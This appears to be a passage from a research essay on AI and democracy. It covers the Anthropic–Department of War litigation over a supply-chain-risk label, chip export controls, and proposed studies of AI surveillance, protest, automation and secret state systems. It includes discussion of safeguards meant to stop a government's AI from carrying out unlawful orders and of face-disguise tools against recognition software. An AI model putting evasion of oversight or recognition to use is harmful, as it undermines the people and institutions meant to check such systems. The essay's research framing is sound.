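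Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but by the time of the ruling it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

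In the second case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing some national security tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains why the result differed. The majority read the second law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. It noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department would need new versions. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views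 on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

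Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, defends the government's position on democratic grounds. He argues that the people who set the terms of war should answer to voters, and that a supplier should not hold a "private veto over lawful operations". An unelected chief executive is a poor substitute for a legislature. But "lawful" includes anything Congress has not yet forbidden, and voters may never learn what officials did in secret programmes. A law against assembling such records on Americans would address both sides' stated concerns, because elected representatives would set the limit and it would apply to every supplier.

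Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the argument over them suggests, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use. A company's refusal, like one general's, also changes little when the government can quickly find a replacement. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

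The case gives some support to the premise that democracies use AI better. Anthropic could criticise its government, sue it and win in one court, none of which a Chinese company could expect to do. But the courts acted slowly, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. A government that wants to lead in AI also tried to punish one of the country's leading AI companies for insisting on limits.

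### Chip controls as a strategy

Amodei supports strong controls on chip exports "to ensure a democratic advantage". Chip exports are relatively easy to control because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of the best chips and of the machines and parts needed to make them. Export controls also threaten freedom at home less than a secret government project would, since they do not require the government to watch its own citizens.

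American policy on chip exports has never strictly separated democracies from autocracies. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have given 18 close allies unlimited access to advanced AI chips and set limits for most other countries. The limited group included democracies such as India, Poland and Switzerland as well as the Gulf monarchies. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May and later approved chip sales to the Gulf.

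The United States has also loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 allowed officials to approve such sales case by case, subject to security conditions and limits on quantity. The H200 was less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained banned from sale to China, but much more powerful than anything the company had been allowed to sell there in the previous two years.

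Supporters of these sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the Chinese government seems determined to end that dependence anyway, since in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20. Selling better chips would help Chinese developers while they wait for Chinese chips to improve. Strict controls therefore make more sense than sales for someone who wants the longest possible lead.

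Even strict export controls on chips would do little to protect Chinese citizens from surveillance, because face recognition and message filtering can run on older chips, which the police already have. Controls can at most slow the development of the most advanced models. They may also make China more hostile, which in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can cancel out the safety gained from a longer lead. The best argument for controls is that they might delay a decisive Chinese advantage and give democracies time to prepare.

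### When a lead would help

A democratic lead in AI would do most for democracy if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, and if an autocracy willing to use that advantage would otherwise gain it. The lead would then deter attacks on countries such as Taiwan, provided that it was large enough for rivals to notice and that the leader convinced them it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Rivals who expect to be destroyed have little to lose by sabotaging the leader's data centres. Limits that each side could verify, starting with limits on AI in nuclear command, would make the leader's assurance easier to believe.

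The leader also has to remain a democracy. This cannot be taken for granted, since Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. Congress could set legal limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons before the technology is ready, and give judges and its own committees enough access to secret programmes to enforce those limits. Suppliers that openly refuse a contract term would need protection from punishment.

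Other democracies also need some power of their own. A handful of American companies hold the lead, and in June 2026 a single export decision in Washington led Anthropic to shut off its newest models. Allies with their own data centres and guaranteed access to the best models could object if an American president misused the technology. Without these, allies relying on a democratic lead would have to trust the American government, whoever won the next election.

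## What should a research agenda on AI and forms of government ask?

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked researchers to study how AI was changing the six factors that shape how democratic a government is, and to look for ways to counter the harmful trends. He deliberately gave no strong advice about which questions to study first, and his questions were broad, such as how far AI would make surveillance cheap and effective. With eight more years of evidence, researchers can now ask narrower questions.

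### Why Dafoe thought the answers mattered

One of Dafoe's three reasons for studying forms of government was the long-run trend in types of regime. If AI keeps making rulers slightly harder to remove, democracies could become rare over several decades without any single dramatic event.

He also wanted to know what the American and Chinese governments would be like when AI became powerful, since both are likely to have a large say in how people use it. The limits on a president's use of AI will depend on whether courts and voters can stop that president.

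Dafoe's third reason was that domestic politics affects which global institutions are feasible. He described four possible bodies for governing AI. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would also check whether countries complied and authorise sanctions against those that didn't. A third would enforce the rules itself, and the most powerful would develop advanced AI outside the control of the great powers.

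A government that hides its AI from its own courts is unlikely to show it to foreign inspectors. A world body with a monopoly on advanced AI would be dangerous if it became totalitarian, so Dafoe asked what anyone knows about building a government that resists totalitarianism. He noted that very thorough surveillance might help countries verify an agreement on AI. Such surveillance could therefore make a treaty possible, but it could also threaten freedom within those countries.

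In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe added a reason to doubt that past trends will continue. Workers and liberal institutions have gained from the technology of the past two centuries, but perhaps only because economies and armies needed them. He asked readers to treat claims like this as hypotheses for further study.

### Does domestic politics matter less if advanced AI comes soon?

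Dafoe wrote in 2018 that questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if AGI came within ten years. That seemed unlikely then. The median AI researcher in a survey he cited gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, though Dafoe warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). People disagree about what counts as AGI, but the ten-year scenario Dafoe described no longer looks remote.

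He is right about slow changes. He cited studies in which Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to automation gave more support to redistribution or to nationalist and radical-right parties. Those voters have to win elections before they can change a government, and inequality may take decades to weaken a democracy.

The argument fails for changes a leader can make quickly. By V-Dem's measure, Congress's power to check the president dropped sharply in one year. If AI helps incumbents stay in power, the condition of a country's courts and legislature when the technology arrives could matter more than any long-run trend.

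*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists in 2029, and a few people end up with extreme power. The scenario is not a forecast, but 2029 is only three years away. A short timeline changes which studies are worth doing. A comparison of regimes that needs 25 years of data would come too late, while a test of rules for military AI could finish within a year.

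### The advisers that came early

Dafoe expected personal advisers to come late, perhaps close to AGI. OpenAI alone now reaches more than one billion people a week, according to its *The work now within reach*. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company passed a billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT.

Most people do not use these assistants mainly for politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu 2026) used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in only 3.9 per cent, even though its definition included questions about how a state benefit works. The collections are not representative, so the share among all users could be quite different. Few people in the political conversations expressed an opinion. Most wanted information, a draft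 or help with a document, and this kind of practical help is close to what Dafoe had in mind.

How much people learn is less clear. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, and its users generally agreed that they understood politics better afterwards. But people who used chatbots every day had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never did, so some of the reported learning may reflect enthusiasm for chatbots.

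Chatbots that can advise people reached the public before any army could replace its soldiers with machines. This weakens arguments that depend on the order in which capabilities arrive, such as the argument that rulers will get their tools first and use them to crush opposition before citizens have anything useful. But citizens aren't safely ahead, because most people in China use assistants that the state censors. Anyone who makes a claim about order has to specify what a tool can do, who can use it and in which country.

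### In what order will capabilities arrive?

Researchers could estimate dates instead of guessing whether governments or their opponents will get AI tools first. For each country, they would estimate when the government gets a tool that passes a fixed test, when its opponents get one that passes a comparable test, and how many months separate the two. A test for citizens' tools might be whether a model on a cheap phone, with no internet connection, can answer 100 questions on censored topics as accurately as the best online model.

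Dafoe's advice on forecasting AI progress is useful here. He wanted forecasters to watch for signs that are relevant, unambiguous and reasonably likely to appear soon. The signs should also be accurate. If E is the event that matters and Y is the sign, then:

P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

The sign should nearly always appear when the event happens, and almost never otherwise. A police force's announcement of a new AI system is a poor sign that machines can do police work, because the system may never function. A better sign would be a force that halves its staff of analysts and still manages a year later.

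The data would come from technical tests, prices, government contracts and staff numbers. Forecasters could publish their predicted dates and check them every year. The results would help legislators decide which safeguards to pass first. If machines that can control a crowd were two years away, a law on who may command them would be urgent.

### Does software that reads messages reduce protest?

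*AI-tocracy* and *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* do not cover language models that read messages, complaints and police files. Researchers should estimate the percentage change in protests after a police force starts using such software. They should make separate estimates for local disputes and nationwide grievances, because surveillance may reduce protests over one but not the other.

As with face recognition, police would probably buy this software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between cities would hide its effect. If it cut protests from 100 a year to 80 in the cities that bought it, those cities would still have more protests than cities without it that had 50.

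A better design would compare cities that ordered the same system in the same month but received it at different times because the supplier had a backlog. The delay would be unrelated to unrest as long as the supplier did not serve the most restless cities first. Researchers would need delivery dates and a record of protests that does not rely on the police.

In China, such records keep disappearing. Police detained the blogger Lu Yuyu in 2016 after he compiled reports of tens of thousands of protests, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that mapped strikes, closed in 2025. Researchers should therefore save copies of contracts and posts as they appear.

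Missing records can also produce a false result. If the software helps censors delete posts about protests, the number of recorded protests will fall even if people protest as often as before. Interviews with people who have left the country could help reveal the unrecorded protests.

A good estimate would help governments decide whether to restrict exports of such software, and help AI companies decide which police forces to refuse as customers.

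### Do people stop asking when the police can read their questions?

Researchers could measure fear with a method from Zu's study, which compared chatbot conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election. Americans did not discuss politics with chatbots much more often after the announcement, but those who discussed it became more opinionated, emotional and extreme. Users in other countries showed no comparable change, so the news is the likely cause.

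Researchers could do the same when a government announces that its police can read chatbot conversations:

chilling effect = change in critical questions in that country − change in other countries

Researchers would need conversations with dates and rough locations, which only one of Zu's three collections has. Companies hold far more, but would have to protect users' identities before sharing anything. Knowing the size of the effect would help companies decide how long to keep conversations and whether to store them where the police can demand them.

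Experiments could also test whether access to an assistant makes people more active in politics. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains a limit on such experiments. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot shows the effect of the assignment, but not the effect of what they then talk about. For example, a therapist and an internet troll who both get a deliberately rude chatbot will have very different conversations. A charity could therefore learn from an experiment what happens when it offers voters an assistant, but not which part of the conversation mattered.

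### Do imported systems keep regimes in power?

The quantity to estimate is how much an imported surveillance system changes a regime's yearly chance of falling. Regimes fall so rarely that a direct comparison would take too long. Suppose half of the world's 92 autocracies imported such systems at random, and a regime without one had a 4 per cent chance of falling each year. These are the years of data that researchers would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

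| Effect of the system | Yearly chance of falling | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 2% | About 25 |
| Cuts the risk by a quarter | 3% | About 115 |

Even this is optimistic, because real governments don't import surveillance at random. Researchers will learn more from frequent events that sometimes lead to a regime's fall, such as protests that spread beyond one city or police units that refuse orders.

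Researchers could use sudden losses of supply to help separate the effect of the technology from the buyer's intentions. When sanctions force a supplier to leave a country, they can compare subsequent arrests and protests there with those in countries that kept the same supplier. They need to know when each system started and stopped working, because contract dates can be years off. They should also record falls of regimes separately from changes of leader. The results would show whether sanctions on suppliers reduce repression, though Pakistan's experience suggests that they may do little if a replacement is available.

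### When do rulers stop needing people?

When a strike threatens a ruler and conceding would remove the risk of revolt, he does better to concede if:

C < D + r × (Y − D)

Here C is the cost of the concession, D is the income that depends on citizens' work, Y is the ruler's total income, and r is the chance that refusing leads to a revolt in which he loses everything. In the earlier example, the ruler has an income of 200 and the concession costs 30. With no risk of revolt, he refuses once D falls below 30. With a 6 per cent risk, he keeps conceding until D falls to about 19. The level of automation at which workers lose their power therefore depends on the risk of revolt.

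Research should therefore estimate how much strikers' gains shrink as D falls. Ports and mines automate at different times, so researchers could compare what strikers won before and after automation with what they won at similar sites that had not yet automated. They would need records of strikers' demands, settlements, staff numbers and government revenue. If strikers began to win much less, workers would know they had limited time to demand lasting rights.

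For soldiers, a comparable figure is the number of people who could each stop an order by refusing it. In a democracy, researchers with official access could follow a practice order from the head of government to the street and count everyone who could block it. If they repeated the exercise every year, parliament would see how quickly automation was reducing that number and could require a minimum before approving new systems. An autocracy is unlikely to allow such an exercise, so researchers there would have to rely on defectors and leaked documents.

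### Which designs stop the state from misusing its own AI?

A LessWrong essay, also called *Extreme power concentration*, suggests reversing the aim of coup-proofing research so that it protects institutions from their leaders. It proposes requiring several people to authorise important actions, making AI models follow the law even when their operator tells them not to, and using audits to make any seizure of power visible.

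Nobody yet knows which safeguards would best stop a government's AI from carrying out unlawful orders. Researchers could build a simulated ministry and ask teams of former officials to make its AI carry out such orders, with each team facing a randomly chosen set of safeguards. They would mainly measure the share of unlawful orders that succeed, but they should also count the lawful orders that the safeguards block, since a government will switch off a system that obstructs ordinary work. The system's logs would provide the data for both measures, and the results would help governments decide what to require when they buy AI.

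The experiment should also vary who appoints the people giving approval. If three people must approve an order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an unlawful one, all three will approve it 0.1 per cent of the time. If one leader appoints all three and two of them always copy the third, the figure rises to 10 per cent. A simulation can't reproduce the fear of losing a job or going to prison, so the real figure could be higher still.

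### How many systems are secret?

Sania and colleagues acknowledged that covert systems leave gaps in what anyone can learn. Some democracies also hide their systems. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, cite a Dutch program that scored people for welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers. Legislators learned of such systems only after leaks.

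Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, and it could give a rough estimate of the number of hidden systems. Suppose journalists find 40 government AI systems in a country, auditors working separately find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists have found 12 of the auditors' 30, or 40 per cent. If they have also found 40 per cent of all the systems, the country has about 100:

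40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different systems, so 42 remain hidden. The true number will be higher if some systems are so secret that neither group could have found them.

For the systems that do come to light, researchers should also measure how long each one ran before the public learned of it, and how long it then took a court or legislature to correct any abuse. They could get the dates from contracts, leaks and court records. Long delays would be a reason to require a public register of government AI, or to give inspectors access to secret systems.

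### What can engineers contribute?

Barez and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, ask what engineers can build to help people resist AI-enabled authoritarianism. They take no position on whether AI is a central cause of the wider authoritarian trend. They identify four gaps: there is little evidence about whether governments use technical safeguards, technical problems remain unsolved, public systems almost never have safeguards on by default, and authoritarian governments already have a large advantage in data and resources.

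Barez and colleagues propose research in three areas. The first is privacy, especially differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record changes the result much. They want a way to train models with billions of parameters using differential privacy while losing less than 3 per cent of their accuracy. The second is explanation, including certificates that a trait such as ethnicity affects a decision by no more than a fixed amount. The third is tools for citizens, such as software that disguises a face from recognition systems.

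Differential privacy can't restrain police who want to identify individuals, because it prevents identification and they would choose not to use it. Explanations are useful only if a court or newspaper can act on them. Both are therefore much more promising in democracies. Barez and colleagues accept that a determined government could ignore an audit's results or force people to hand over data. In reply to critics who see policy as the real obstacle, they argue that many countries can't currently check whether an opaque AI system obeys the law.

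Citizens can use disguise tools without the government's permission, so the tools could help in autocracies too. Barez and colleagues point to the encryption program PGP and the anonymous browser Tor as cheap tools that shifted some power to citizens. But governments can ban disguise tools or update their software to defeat them. Albert, Penney and colleagues warned in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that research on making AI harder to fool can also help governments suppress dissent and can hinder outsiders who want to investigate a system.

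Researchers could measure how long a disguise keeps working by having volunteers wear it in front of successive versions of commercial face-recognition software. They would estimate the share of volunteers whom the software identifies after each update and the share whom human observers notice because of the disguise. Activists could then judge whether the disguise was safer than an ordinary mask.

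### Who is doing this research?

The LessWrong essay estimates that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on extreme power concentration. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a recent agenda with a different focus, treats AI systems as holders of power alongside states, companies and the public. It asks whether models with different training come to use power in similar ways. That question matters to rulers who expect machines to be more obedient than soldiers, but it doesn't address how long regimes last.

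In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an agenda for its research institute with four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in real use, and AI's role in AI research. None of the four is specifically about forms of government. The institute can use information from inside the company, some of which outside researchers may be unable to get. But Anthropic sells AI to governments, so outsiders would need access to the same evidence to check the institute's findings about those customers.
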